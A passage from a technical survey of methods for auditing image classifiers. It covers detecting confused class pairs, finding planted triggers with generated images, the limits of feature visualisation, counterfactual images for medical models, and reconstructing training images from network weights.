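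The alternative is to test tools on faults that nobody planted. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020), in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors*, did this with DeepInspect, a tool that looks for pairs of classes a network has trouble separating. It runs unlabelled images through the network and groups them by the label the network predicts. For each class a and neuron i, it computes pᵢ(a), the share of images in which that neuron is active. The distance between two classes is

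Δ(a, b) = √ Σᵢ (pᵢ(a) − pᵢ(b))²

If the distance is unusually small, DeepInspect reports that the network may confuse the two classes. It also reports a possible bias when two classes lie at very different distances from a third:

bias(a, b, c) = |Δ(c, a) − Δ(c, b)| / (Δ(c, a) + Δ(c, b))

In one network, "baby" lay much closer to "woman" than to "man", and the network often labelled men holding babies as women.

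To check DeepInspect's reports, Tian and colleagues counted the networks' mistakes on labelled test images. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 types of object, 178 of the 3,160 possible pairs had unusually high confusion rates. DeepInspect flagged 394 pairs, including 138 of those 178, so 35% of its flags were correct and it found 78% of the confused pairs. If pairs had been flagged at random, about 6% of the flags would have been correct.

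The paper's headline figures are much higher, with an average precision of 72.6% for confusion and 66.8% for bias, but they apply only to the 1% of pairs that DeepInspect ranked as most suspicious. On COCO, all 31 of these pairs were truly confused, but they made up only 17% of all the truly confused pairs. At the tool's normal setting, average precision for confusion on the same five combinations of network and data was about 29%. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it was 5%. Among the top 1% of ImageNet pairs, a simpler method that compares the final layer's weights for each class had a precision of 32%, compared with 22% for DeepInspect.

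These results are worse than many reported for planted flaws, but they are a better guide to what a user can expect, because the networks were widely used and their faults had arisen on their own. The reports also had some practical value. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers collected 105 extra images of objects from the most confused pairs and retrained the COCO network, and its confusion between baseball bats and gloves fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

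"Bias" has a broad meaning here, however. One of the largest biases on ImageNet was between Eskimo dogs and rapeseed with respect to Siberian huskies, which only means that the network confuses huskies with Eskimo dogs more often than with rapeseed, a flowering crop. The precision for bias errors therefore doesn't show how precise the tool is at finding discrimination.

Natural faults also have a drawback as test cases, because researchers can confirm them only with the right labels, and a test set with those labels would have revealed the faults anyway. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that if all cows carry the same label, DeepInspect can't detect that a network does worse on brown cows than on black ones.

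Datasets with many extra labels can help avoid this problem. Stefanowski reports that networks trained on face photographs, including CelebA, consistently classified people wearing neckties as not smiling. Neckties are also a strong proxy for gender in CelebA. Nobody planted this fault, but anyone with necktie labels can verify it. Researchers could withhold such labels while investigators inspect the network with different tools, then use the labels to count the faults found and the false alarms.

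## Generated images as a way to find a classifier's bugs

Like test sets, heatmaps, concept scores and DeepInspect depend on images the investigator already has. Suppose a network labels photographs containing a fork as cicadas. None of these tools will reveal the fault if the investigator's collection contains no forks. If it does contain forks, Casper and colleagues point out that checking how the network labels them may work as well as an interpretability tool. The alternative is to choose the output "cicada" and compute an image that produces it.

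### Activation maximisation

The basic technique, activation maximisation, dates from 2009. As Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, explain, a heatmap concerns the network's response to one image, while activation maximisation is meant to show what a unit responds to in general. The unit can be a single activation inside the network or the score for a class. With a(x) for its activation on an image x, the procedure is:

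1. Freeze the network's weights and fill x with random noise.
2. Compute the gradient ∇a(x), which gives, for each pixel, how fast the activation would rise if that pixel's value increased slightly.
3. Move all the pixels a small step in that direction: x ← x + η∇a(x), where η is the size of the step.
4. Repeat until the activation stops rising. The final image is a feature visualisation.

Without constraints, the generated image is usually fine-grained static that activates the unit strongly but means nothing to a person. Investigators therefore penalize abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. They also shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these transformations can build up.

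An image generator imposes a stronger constraint. This second network, G, has learned to turn a list of numbers w into a realistic picture. The investigator adjusts w instead of the pixels to maximise a(G(w)), so every candidate is a picture the generator can produce. Strong constraints make the images easier to recognise, but they can also add plausible details that don't reflect anything the classifier has learned. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which one team deliberately kept its constraints weak for this reason.

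### Twelve triggers in an ImageNet classifier

To measure whether generated images help people find faults, Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, each of which made it give a particular wrong answer. Four were patches, small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley emoji that made the classifier label any image "bullfrog". Four were styles, which redrew the whole image in a texture such as elephant skin. Four were ordinary objects that already appeared in some photographs, including the fork that triggered the label "cicada".

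The researchers planted the triggers by training the network further on a dataset with a few altered or relabelled images. For patches, they altered one image in 3,000. The patches and styles made the network give the wrong answer on 82% to 100% of test images, and the objects did so on 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Casper and colleagues consider the object triggers the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet will learn to link forks with certain classes, such as food.

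They first tested 16 heatmap tools on an easy version of the task, pasting the patch triggers into photographs and measuring how well each heatmap matched the patch's true position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines in an image without using the network. The only tool that consistently beat it was occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes. Five others did modestly better on average. The better results for heatmaps on planted hospital tags may therefore be less impressive than they seem, since a printed tag has sharp outlines that an edge detector might also pick up.

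The nine generation methods had a harder task, because they received no images containing the triggers. The fork shows how they differ:

- **Feature visualisation** maximised the score for "cicada". The researchers tried building the image from waves and from a small pattern-producing network. They also tried maximising the ten internal activations that most increased the "cicada" score.
- **Patch methods** optimised a small square that they pasted at random positions into random photographs until the network answered "cicada". One adjusted the pixels of the square directly. Another, TABOR, came from security research and added penalties to keep the trigger small. A third drew the square with an image generator and adjusted the generator's internal activations. A fourth, new in this study, retrained the generator itself so that it would produce many different squares.
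- **SNAFUE**, the other new method, used squares from an image generator as search queries. It looked for pieces of real images that produced similar activations in the network, then kept those that worked best when pasted into photographs.

Each method produced ten images per trigger. A hundred people per method then tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Another hundred people saw the images from all nine methods. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over each type of trigger.

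| Method | Fork | Objects | Patches | Styles | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class score, waves | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Class score, pattern network | 83 | 45 | 62 | 6 | 37 |
| Internal activations, waves | 6 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 12 |
| Internal activations, pattern network | 39 | 33 | 29 | 10 | 24 |
| TABOR | 1 | 9 | 20 | 27 | 18 |
| Patch, pixels | 90 | 25 | 48 | 18 | 30 |
| Patch, image generator | 98 | 80 | 51 | 12 | 47 |
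| Patch, retrained generator | 1 | 71 | 42 | 13 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 71 | 77 | 29 | 10 | 39 |
| All nine together | 88 | 81 | 58 | 8 | 49 |

The best methods found the object triggers about 80% of the time, which is encouraging because object triggers are the most realistic kind. No method worked on the style triggers. The methods also failed unpredictably. With the retrained generator, every participant identified the sandwich but only 1% identified the fork. A score so far below chance suggests that the images led people to a wrong answer.

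The test was easier than a real search in several ways. Each method started from the wrong answer that the trigger produces, whereas an auditor who didn't know about the cicadas would have to generate and study images for all 1,000 classes. Participants also chose from a list of options. TABOR's images for the styles looked like random noise, yet participants still chose correctly 27% of the time. Casper and colleagues suspect that the noise happened to resemble the right option more than the others. They add that planted triggers, like the narrowly trained flaws in language models, may be easier to find than natural faults.

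Casper and colleagues then ran the 2024 contest on the same network. One team improved the retrained-generator method and beat the 49% record. The network also contained four secret object triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant), and two of the five entries named all four. Both had compared the network with a clean one, which narrows the search to what changed when the triggers were planted, but an auditor looking for an ordinary bug has no clean copy.

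Another entry, Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024), automatically captioned its generated images. The caption for the fork trigger was "there is a fork that is sitting on a plate with a fork". The caption for the apple was "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", which would have been little help to an auditor. A third team found that maximising a class score tends to bring out the strongest normal features of the class, so an image for "cicada" may mostly show cicadas and hide the fork.

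### Faults that nobody planted

Casper and colleagues also ran SNAFUE on an ImageNet classifier without planted triggers. The method searched 265,457 pieces of real images and tested the most promising ones by pasting them into 50 photographs of a given class. Adding a cat to a photograph of an envelope could change the network's label to "carton", and adding a young child to a photograph of a bicycle built for two could change it to "tricycle". The researchers attribute both errors to biases in the training data. Presumably many of the tricycle photographs in ImageNet include children.

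To see how common such faults were, the researchers tried to make the network mistake each of the 1,000 classes for the five classes it most often confused with that class. Of the 50,000 image pieces they selected, 6.9% produced the intended wrong answer in at least half of the photographs. For comparison, pieces cut from the centre of images of the wrong class succeeded 10.4% of the time. Unrelated classes were much harder to confuse. When the researchers tried to make clothing look like traffic objects, such as fire engines and street signs, only one of 1,000 pieces worked at least half the time.

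SNAFUE has the advantage of testing its suggestions on real photographs, using pieces of real images that people can easily describe. However, the network would not normally receive collages such as an envelope with a cat pasted on it at random. To confirm that the tricycle fault matters in practice, researchers would have to collect unedited photographs of children on tandems and count the wrong answers. A failed search also proves little, because when the researchers added the four planted patches to the image collection, SNAFUE ranked the right patch among its top ten in only two of the four cases.

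### Whether networks process these images like photographs

A feature visualisation is supposed to explain how a network handles ordinary images. If it does, Geirhos and colleagues argue, the network should process a visualisation for "cat" in much the same way as a photograph of a cat. They tested this in Inception-V1, a standard ImageNet classifier, by comparing the activations in every layer. They used rank correlation, which is high when the same units are strongly active for both images. For each layer, they needed three averages:

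- s₁, the similarity between photographs of the same class
- s₀, the similarity between photographs of different classes
- s_v, the similarity between visualisations and photographs of the same class

They then rescaled the result so that 1 means "as similar as two photographs of the same class" and 0 means "no more similar than photographs of unrelated things":

score = (s_v − s₀) / (s₁ − s₀)

If two cat photographs have a similarity of 0.6, a cat photograph and an aeroplane photograph 0.2, and a cat visualisation and a cat photograph 0.3, the score is 0.25. The scores were close to zero in the first two thirds of Inception-V1's layers, where the activations for a cat visualisation resembled those for real cats about as little as they resembled those for pizzas or aeroplanes. Similarity rose only in the last third, and even there, similar activations could have arisen in different ways.

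The mismatch extended to layers that researchers usually describe as detecting parts of objects. Some mismatch in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a visualisation can have odd colours or textures and still show a cat. The mismatch in later layers is good evidence against using these images to explain how the network recognises real cats. It is weaker evidence against using them to look for bugs, because a strange image that makes someone suspect forks is still useful if photographs of forks then confirm the suspicion. The test also covered only one visualisation method in one network, and it didn't include patches pasted into photographs, which did best in the trigger experiment.

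Geirhos and colleagues also proved that no amount of refinement can make such images reliable on their own. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and a perfect visualisation method finds that a picture of a striped cat activates it most and a blank wall least. The unit might respond at 0.9 to every cat, or it might respond to almost nothing except that exact picture. An investigator couldn't tell which from the two images.

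The theorem makes this precise. Let Φ(f) stand for the two extreme images and their activations, and let D be any rule for predicting the unit's response to other images from Φ(f). For every neural-network unit f and every rule D, there is another unit f′ with the same visualisation, Φ(f′) = Φ(f), for which

max |f′(x) − D(x)| ≥ ½(f_max − f_min)

The maximum is over all possible images x. But an investigator who ignores the visualisations and always predicts the halfway value, here 0.5, can never be wrong by more than this amount, so the visualisations can't guarantee any improvement. The result also holds for networks trained in the ordinary way. A second theorem shows that the visualisations can't even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Guarantees are possible only with strong prior knowledge, for example that the activation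 is constant or a straight-line function of a single input.

The first theorem concerns the worst case, and one badly predicted image is enough to satisfy it. It doesn't show that units in real networks usually behave like the one that responds to a single picture, but it does mean that an investigator has to test other images to find out. Geirhos and colleagues therefore recommend using feature visualisation to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis, and always together with real examples. They also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualisations are misleading while its behaviour on ordinary images stays almost the same, so they advise outside auditors not to rely on the visualisations.

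### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image starts from a real photograph instead of noise. A generator changes the photograph as little as possible while reversing the classifier's decision, and the investigator looks at what changed. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that detects smiles. If the generator reverses the decision by altering the mouth, the classifier is probably using the right evidence. In the example, the generator leaves the mouth unchanged and makes a watermark more opaque, which suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark.

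The counterfactuals also need checking, because the generator may change several things at once. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) tests generators on tissue images in which the researchers deliberately linked the diagnosis to the hospital that supplied the image. A second model, trained on data without this link, predicts both the tissue type and the hospital, so it can help show which of the two a counterfactual has changed.

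Skin-cancer detection provides the clearest case of counterfactual images revealing faults that nobody had planted. In the 2023 preprint *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited two academic classifiers, two smartphone apps and a model that imitates the winner of a public competition. They tested how well the classifiers distinguished melanoma from harmless growths that look like it. For each classifier, they trained generators to turn a photograph into two versions, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one as malignant. Comparing these two versions with each other, rather than with the original, cancels out any distortion that the generator adds to both.

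Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these pairs, in random order and without knowing which version was which. They described the differences in their own words, so they could report differences nobody had thought to ask about. The most common was darker pigment in the growth, which doctors also treat as a warning sign. But they also noticed changes outside the growth, in the texture of the surrounding skin, the amount of hair and the colour of the whole image. For one classifier, they noted a pinker background in 42% of the pairs.

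DeGrave and colleagues confirmed the colour finding on real images. They shifted the colours of all 20,260 photographs in one collection and recorded how each classifier's output changed. Pinker photographs led to more benign predictions from DeepDerm, one of the academic models, and more malignant ones from Scanoma, one of the apps, as the counterfactuals had suggested. The largest change was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is strong evidence that the classifiers use colour, because the researchers changed nothing else. A different lamp or camera could easily cause a similar shift in colour.

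The other findings are less certain. The researchers could not reliably change most of the other attributes in a real photograph without affecting something else, so the evidence on hair and skin texture comes mainly from generated images. The number of pairs in which a difference appears also does not measure how much that difference affects the classifier, because the number depends on how often the attribute occurs and how easily a dermatologist can spot it.

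This uncertainty matters most for skin tone. In photographs taken without a dermatologist's magnifying instrument, darker surrounding skin was the second most common difference, and it consistently went with a malignant prediction. It was most prominent for the competition-style model, which had trained only on light skin. The change could be a darker skin tone, a shadow or a different camera exposure, and the generator doesn't separate these. Earlier research had found that skin-cancer classifiers perform worse on darker skin, and the counterfactuals suggest a possible cause.

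Ma and Quinzan test for this kind of dependence more directly. They use a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to alter the patient's race or gender in an image, and then test statistically whether a medical classifier's predictions change. Petersen and colleagues' objection about changing a patient's sex applies here too, except that the generator's training data largely determines which other bodily features change.

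*DocVCE* (2025), a study of document classifiers, found a shortcut by chance. Its counterfactuals showed that adding or deleting an identification number was sometimes enough to change the predicted type of document. Earlier work had found the same shortcut in the same datasets using heatmaps. The agreement between two very different methods makes the finding more credible, but it also shows that older tools could detect the fault.

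Counterfactual images can also help to clear a classifier of suspicion. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, studied a network that predicts a genetic marker of bowel cancer from stained tissue. Staining can vary between laboratories, so the network might have relied on the colour of the dye instead of the shape of the tissue. For each original image x and counterfactual x′, the researchers made two hybrids, x_s with the original tissue and the new staining, and x_t with the new tissue and the original staining. If f is the network's score for the marker, the contribution of staining is

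½[(f(x_s) − f(x)) + (f(x′) − f(x_t))]

and the contribution of tissue is the rest of the change. Suppose the original scores −2, the counterfactual 4, the staining hybrid −1 and the tissue hybrid 2. Then staining accounts for 1.5 points of the six-point change and tissue for 4.5. In the actual study, most of the change came from the tissue. The split is only approximate, as Žigutytė and colleagues note, because software can't transfer staining without slightly affecting the tissue's appearance.

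They also ran the counterfactuals through three classifiers built on other pretrained networks, to check whether the changes moved their predictions in the same direction. This can show that a change isn't peculiar to one network. But the three classifiers were trained on the same group of patients as the original, so they could all have learned the same shortcut. A more independent check would be to test the suggested tissue features on real slides of known marker status from other hospitals.

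## Rebuilding training images from a classifier's weights

Activation maximisation rarely reproduces any particular training photograph. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered recognisable training images from small classifiers using only the network's design, its weights and the range of values a pixel can take.

### Why the weights carry traces of the images

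A classifier with two classes, labelled 1 and −1, gives an output f(θ; x) for an image x, where θ is the list of all its weights. A positive output means class 1 and a negative output class −1. If y is the correct label, y·f(θ; x) is positive when the classifier is right, and larger when it is more confident.

Training tries to reduce the total of log(1 + e^(−y·f)) over all training images. This total never reaches zero, so even after the network has classified every image correctly, it can reduce the loss further by making its weights larger. The weights therefore keep growing, but the proportions between them settle. Haim and colleagues rely on theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky, which describe those proportions. After suitable rescaling, the weights approach a solution of the first-order conditions for this problem:

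minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training image i

In words, the weights should be as small as possible while every training image still scores at least 1 for its correct class. Images that score exactly 1 are on the margin. They are the ones the network classifies least confidently. The conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions, include the constraint above and the following:

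θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ)

λᵢ ≥ 0, and λᵢ = 0 unless yᵢ f(θ; xᵢ) = 1

The top line is the stationarity condition. The gradient ∇f(θ; xᵢ) is a list with one number per weight, giving how fast the output for image xᵢ would rise if that weight increased slightly. (In activation maximisation, the gradient was taken with respect to the pixels instead.) The coefficient λᵢ measures how much image i contributes. The trained weights are therefore a weighted sum of gradients, one for each image on the margin.

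Each training step adds every image's gradient to the weights, in proportion to how much that image still contributes to the loss. Late in training, confidently classified images contribute almost nothing, so most of the sum comes from the images on the margin.

The theorems assume that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Simple ReLU networks, whose neurons compute max(0, ·), meet this condition if only the first layer has bias terms (constants added to a neuron's input). The theorems also assume that training proceeds in infinitely small steps and reaches a point where every training image is correctly classified. Even then, the stationarity condition holds exactly only in the limit of infinitely long training.

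The condition provides one equation for each weight. The study's main network for colour photographs had about 4.07 million weights, and its 500 training images contained about 1.54 million pixel values. Having more equations than unknowns makes recovery plausible but doesn't guarantee a single solution, because the equations are not linear and some may be redundant.

### Searching for images that fit

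To reconstruct the images, Haim and colleagues kept θ fixed and treated the images and coefficients as unknowns. They minimised this reconstruction loss over m candidate images:

L = α₁ ‖θ − Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇f(θ; xᵢ)‖² + α₂ Σ max(−λᵢ, 0) + α₃ L_prior

The first term measures how badly the candidates violate the stationarity condition. The second penalises negative coefficients. L_prior encodes what the investigator already knows about the data, here only that pixel values lie between −1 and 1. The constants α₁, α₂ and α₃ weight the three terms.

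The procedure was as follows:

1. Create twice as many candidates as there were training images, with half assigned to each class. An outsider would need only an upper limit on the number of training images.
2. Fill the candidates with random noise and give them random coefficients between 0 and 1.
3. Adjust pixels and coefficients together for 100,000 steps to reduce L.
4. Repeat the search 100 times with different settings.

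Haim and colleagues tried this on two networks. One separated animals from vehicles and was trained on 500 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images. The other separated odd from even digits and was trained on 500 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both networks were fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives every output of the previous layer, and had two layers of 1,000 neurons. Training lasted a million epochs, or passes through the data, and the first layer started from unusually small random weights. The networks correctly classified 77.6% of new photographs and 88.0% of new digits.

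The search recovered dozens of training images, somewhat noisy but easy to recognise. Maximising the network's output, by contrast, produced blurry pictures typical of a class. The first layer's weights, viewed directly as images, resembled at most three or four training examples.

The 100 searches produced 100,000 candidates, many of them noise. To identify the successes, Haim and colleagues compared the candidates with the real training set, averaged the closest ones for each training image, and displayed the best matches. An outsider couldn't do this without the training set. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Data Reconstruction Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, object that choosing results this way relies on information an attacker would not have.

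With so many candidates, some could also resemble training images by chance. The best evidence against this is that the good matches were for images on the margin, as the theory predicts. Chance matches would probably not favour those images. A more direct control would be to match the same candidates against 500 other photographs of animals and vehicles.

Some of the unusual training conditions didn't matter much. Reconstruction worked about as well after 10,000 epochs as after a million, and it worked on a network with bias terms in every hidden layer, which the theorems don't cover. The small starting weights mattered more, since reconstructions were worse with ordinary starting weights even when the network had trained on only 10 or 50 images. Larger training sets also made recovery harder.

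### More classes and more ordinary training

Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks*, extended the method to networks with several classes. Such a network computes a score fⱼ for each class j, so they replaced the single output with the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

L = ‖θ − Σ λᵢ ∇[f_yᵢ(θ; xᵢ) − max fⱼ(θ; xᵢ)]‖²

The maximum is over all the incorrect classes. The researchers trained networks on 500 images, divided into either two classes or ten, and could reconstruct many more of the images from the ten-class network. They suggest this is because more classes put more images on a margin. But the ten-class network classified only 32% of new images correctly, which is far too inaccurate to deploy.

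Buzaglo and colleagues also removed the need for small starting weights by using weight decay, which continually pulls weights towards zero during training. With suitable weight decay, they recovered more images than they did from networks with small starting weights. This makes the risk more realistic, because weight decay is much more common than small starting weights. *ImpMIA* (2025) explains why a similar equation holds with weight decay. When training settles, the pull towards zero balances the pull from the training images, so the weights are again a sum of the images' gradients.

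The size of the training set remained a limitation. The largest experiment used 5,000 photographs in 100 classes and a network with two layers of 10,000 neurons each, or about 26,000 weights per photograph. Only a few dozen reconstructions scored above 0.4 on SSIM, an index of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. Buzaglo and colleagues treat 0.4 as a rough threshold for a good reconstruction.

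### One point becomes two

Haim and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't fully explain why the search finds real training images when nothing guarantees a unique solution. Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Prior, No Leakage* that, without the prior term, many other datasets satisfy the same equation.

Their splitting lemma is easiest to follow when the input is a single number x. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, wx + b), and the network multiplies the result by v. While wx + b is positive, the neuron is active and contributes v(wx + b) to the output. The gradient then has three entries for this neuron:

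- for v, the entry is wx + b
- for w, it is vx
- for b, it is v

Each entry either changes in a straight line with x or stays constant. If w and v are 1 and b is 0, the three entries are (x, x, 1). A training point at 2 with coefficient λ = 1 therefore contributes (2, 2, 1) to the weighted sum. Now replace it with two points of the same class, at 1 and 3, each with coefficient ½:

½(1, 1, 1) + ½(3, 3, 1) = (2, 2, 1)

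The sum is unchanged, so the stationarity condition can't distinguish the single point from the pair.

The replacement works only if the same neurons are active at all three points. Suppose another neuron computes max(0, x − 1.5), also with v = 1. It is active at 2 and 3 but not at 1. The original point contributes (0.5, 2, 1) through this neuron, while the pair contributes (0.75, 1.5, 0.5), so the equation no longer holds.

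The lemma allows an image x with coefficient λ to be split into two along any direction ν that does not change which neurons are active or which class is predicted. The two images are x + sν, with coefficient λt/(s + t), and x − tν, with coefficient λs/(s + t), where s and t are the distances moved.

The merging lemma does the reverse, showing that two images with the same label and the same active neurons can be replaced by one. The new image is their average weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, and its coefficient is λ₁ + λ₂. For example, a photograph of a dog and one of a horse could merge into a blend that nobody photographed, and the reconstruction loss would be just as low for the blend as for the two originals.

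An attacker could rule out some false solutions by checking the network's outputs, because real training points on the margin must all have outputs of the same size. In the one-dimensional example with only the first neuron, the outputs at 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 2 and 3, so these can't all be training points on the margin. Haim and colleagues left the same-size condition out of their loss because they didn't know what that size would be before rescaling.

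Refael and colleagues therefore proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer that satisfy the KKT conditions exactly. If the training images leave at least one direction in the space of possible images unused, infinitely many alternative datasets have all their points on the margin. Every point in such a dataset can be arbitrarily far from every real training image.

For example, if a corner pixel is 0 in every training image, the stationarity condition forces every neuron's weight for that pixel to be zero, so the network ignores it. Splitting each training image into two copies, with corner values of 1,000 and −1,000, then doesn't change the network's outputs, and the two corner values cancel in the weighted sum.

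These copies still show the same digit, even though they are very far from the original by the usual measure of distance. An attacker could use the weights to work out which directions don't affect the neurons, then remove each candidate's components in those directions. So although the theorem proves that the equation has many solutions, this gives less privacy than the unlimited distance suggests. Splits in directions that do affect the neurons could hide more of the image, but their size is limited because a large enough split would switch a neuron on or off.

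### When the equation does identify the data

Whether the reconstruction is unique depends on the type of network. *Data Reconstruction* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer whose neurons raise their input to a power instead of computing max(0, ·). With power 1, the network is linear, and the equation determines only a weighted sum of the training images. With power 2, it determines only a weighted sum of the products of pairs of pixels. With power 3 or higher, it can determine every margin image exactly.

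In the one-dimensional example, cubing helps because the split now changes the sum. The gradient for w is proportional to x³, which is 8 at the original point but averages 14 over the points at 1 and 3.

However, the guarantee requires a very wide network. For cubic neurons and images with d pixel values, the proof requires at least d(d + 1)/2 neurons. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072 values, so the minimum is about 4.7 million neurons, compared with 1,000 per layer in the networks that Haim and colleagues attacked. The proof also assumes that the training images are independent and scaled to the same length. It shows that reconstruction can be exact in principle, but it doesn't explain the successes with ordinary networks.

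Shen and colleagues cite a proof by Loo and others that an attacker can recover the entire training set of an extremely wide network if the attacker also knows its starting weights. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) continues this work for networks of limited width.

Even when the data are identifiable, the search may not find them. Shen and colleagues ran the method of Haim and colleagues on a network trained on 500 images and tracked its progress. The reconstruction loss fell steadily, but the candidate images became more like the training images at first and then less like them. An attacker who saw only the falling loss would have thought the candidates were still improving.

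### Taking away what the attacker knows

Refael and colleagues tested how much the search depends on prior knowledge. They trained a network for 500,000 epochs on 500 artificial points in 784 dimensions, all at distance 1 from the origin. They then started the search at various distances from the origin. Starting at distance 1 represents an attacker who knows the scale of the data, and other distances represent weaker knowledge.

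Every search ended with a loss between 330 and 332, but the best reconstructions were further from the training data when the starting distance was further from 1. So the loss gave almost no indication of which search had come closest. It is less clear whether the searches found true alternative solutions. The loss for the real training data would be a useful comparison, because if it were near zero, values around 330 would mean that all the searches had got stuck.

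Another test adjusted the first layer's bias terms in the original study's photograph classifier, without retraining, so that it behaved as if every pixel value in its training data had been higher by a fixed amount. The test also dropped the penalty for impossible pixel values. The reconstructions retained vague features of a few training images at a shift of 0.5 and were useless at a shift of 5. Many looked like averages of several training images, as the merging lemma predicts.

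Refael and colleagues suggest keeping such a shift secret as a defence, though they concede that an attacker might infer it from the model. The secret seems weak because the shift is one number for all pixels, so an attacker could try many values and keep the one that produces recognisable pictures. Anyone who uses the classifier must also apply the shift to new images, so the software around the model could reveal it.

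They also conclude that longer training makes reconstruction harder. Their argument uses a lower bound on how far a training image x can split in a chosen direction:

room to split ≥ minimum over neurons j of |wⱼ·x + bⱼ| / (ε + γ|vⱼ| Σ λᵢ)

The numerator measures how far neuron j is from switching on or off. The number ε measures how far the network is from satisfying the stationarity condition, and γ is an upper limit on how far the training data extend in the chosen direction. If the data don't extend in that direction at all, γ is 0. In that case, with a numerator of 0.1, reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the room to split from 1 to 10. Longer training should reduce ε, so false solutions can lie further from the truth.

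This conclusion comes only from the theorem, as the researchers did not compare attacks on networks trained for different lengths of time. More distant false solutions exist, but a search may not reach one. Haim and colleagues had reported that more training improved reconstruction, although their comparison of 10,000 and a million epochs showed little difference. Longer training is therefore not yet an established privacy measure.

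### Plausible images that were never in the training set

Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Reconstruction*, had already found signs of the problem in experiments. They searched for images that would reproduce the original weights when used to train a new network. They started the search from random noise, the real training images, or other CIFAR-10 photographs not used to train the original network. The table gives the squared distance between the original weights and those obtained from the reconstructed images.

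| Starting point | Linear classifier | Network with one hidden layer | What the search returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0011 | 0.00006 | Noise |
| Real training images | 0.0014 | 0.0017 | Images close to the training data |
| Unseen photographs | 0.0030 | 0.0064 | The unseen photographs |

In both cases, noise reproduced the weights more closely than the real training images did. An attacker who picked the result with the smallest error would have picked the noise. This is unsurprising for the linear classifier, because its weights contain far too little information to identify individual images.

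Runkel and colleagues then tested the method of Buzaglo and colleagues by starting its search from photographs the classifier hadn't been trained on. The search mostly returned those photographs, but it also produced one real training image, which suggests that the weights can sometimes steer the search towards the training data. Because a search that starts from realistic photographs can easily end with them, the experiment doesn't show how often an attacker starting from noise would be misled.

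A smaller example is closer to a real attack. The researchers started from carefully scaled noise and displayed five of the reconstructions. Four were among the ten that best matched real training images. The other ranked 51st but looked about as plausible, and only a comparison with the training data showed that it was a worse match.

### What a success or a failure can prove

A convincing reconstruction does not prove that an image was in the training set, because it could be a blend of several training images or come mainly from the starting point or the prior. A face assembled from two patients' photographs might look real but belong to neither patient. It might still reveal something about both, so a wrong reconstruction isn't necessarily harmless.

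A model's owner, who has the training data, can run a stronger test. The owner could train a second network in the same way but without a particular image, then run the same reconstruction search on both networks. If a close copy of the image repeatedly appears only when the image was in the training set, that is good evidence of leakage. An outsider can't make this comparison, but could check whether the same image emerges from many different starting points. Such agreement would be weaker evidence, because several searches could converge on the same blend of training images.

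*ImpMIA* uses the stationarity condition for membership inference instead of reconstruction. It checks whether the gradients of specific records help explain the weights. This should avoid part of the non-uniqueness problem, because the investigator doesn't have to consider every possible image. But the investigator must already have the right record, and similar records may have similar gradients.

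Failed reconstructions are inconclusive too. The attacker may have used a poor starting point or too little prior knowledge, and a better search might succeed on the same weights. The method also targets images on the margin, so it can miss images that the network has memorised in other ways.

Wen and colleagues compared ten reconstruction methods, and none recovered a training set exactly. The method of Haim and colleagues scored only 0.039 on SSIM for a convolutional network trained on 1,000 celebrity photographs. Haim and colleagues had also struggled with convolutional networks, so the low score is weak evidence about how the method performs on the fully connected networks where it had worked. When the training set grew to 20,000 images, the score rose slightly to 0.047, although a separate measure of memorisation fell from 1.00 to 0.30. The score probably rose because a poor reconstruction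 had more images to resemble by chance.

They also showed that reconstruction can miss something a model has learned. They trained a network on photographs that included some with a black square in one corner, a planted signal that such networks are known to memorise strongly. Only two of the methods they examined, DeepInversion and Revealer, clearly reproduced the square. DeepInversion uses statistics that the network stores about its training images, and Revealer relies on an image generator trained on similar photographs. An auditor who tried only the other methods would have missed the square. A privacy guarantee therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the model.

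### Judging bias from recovered images

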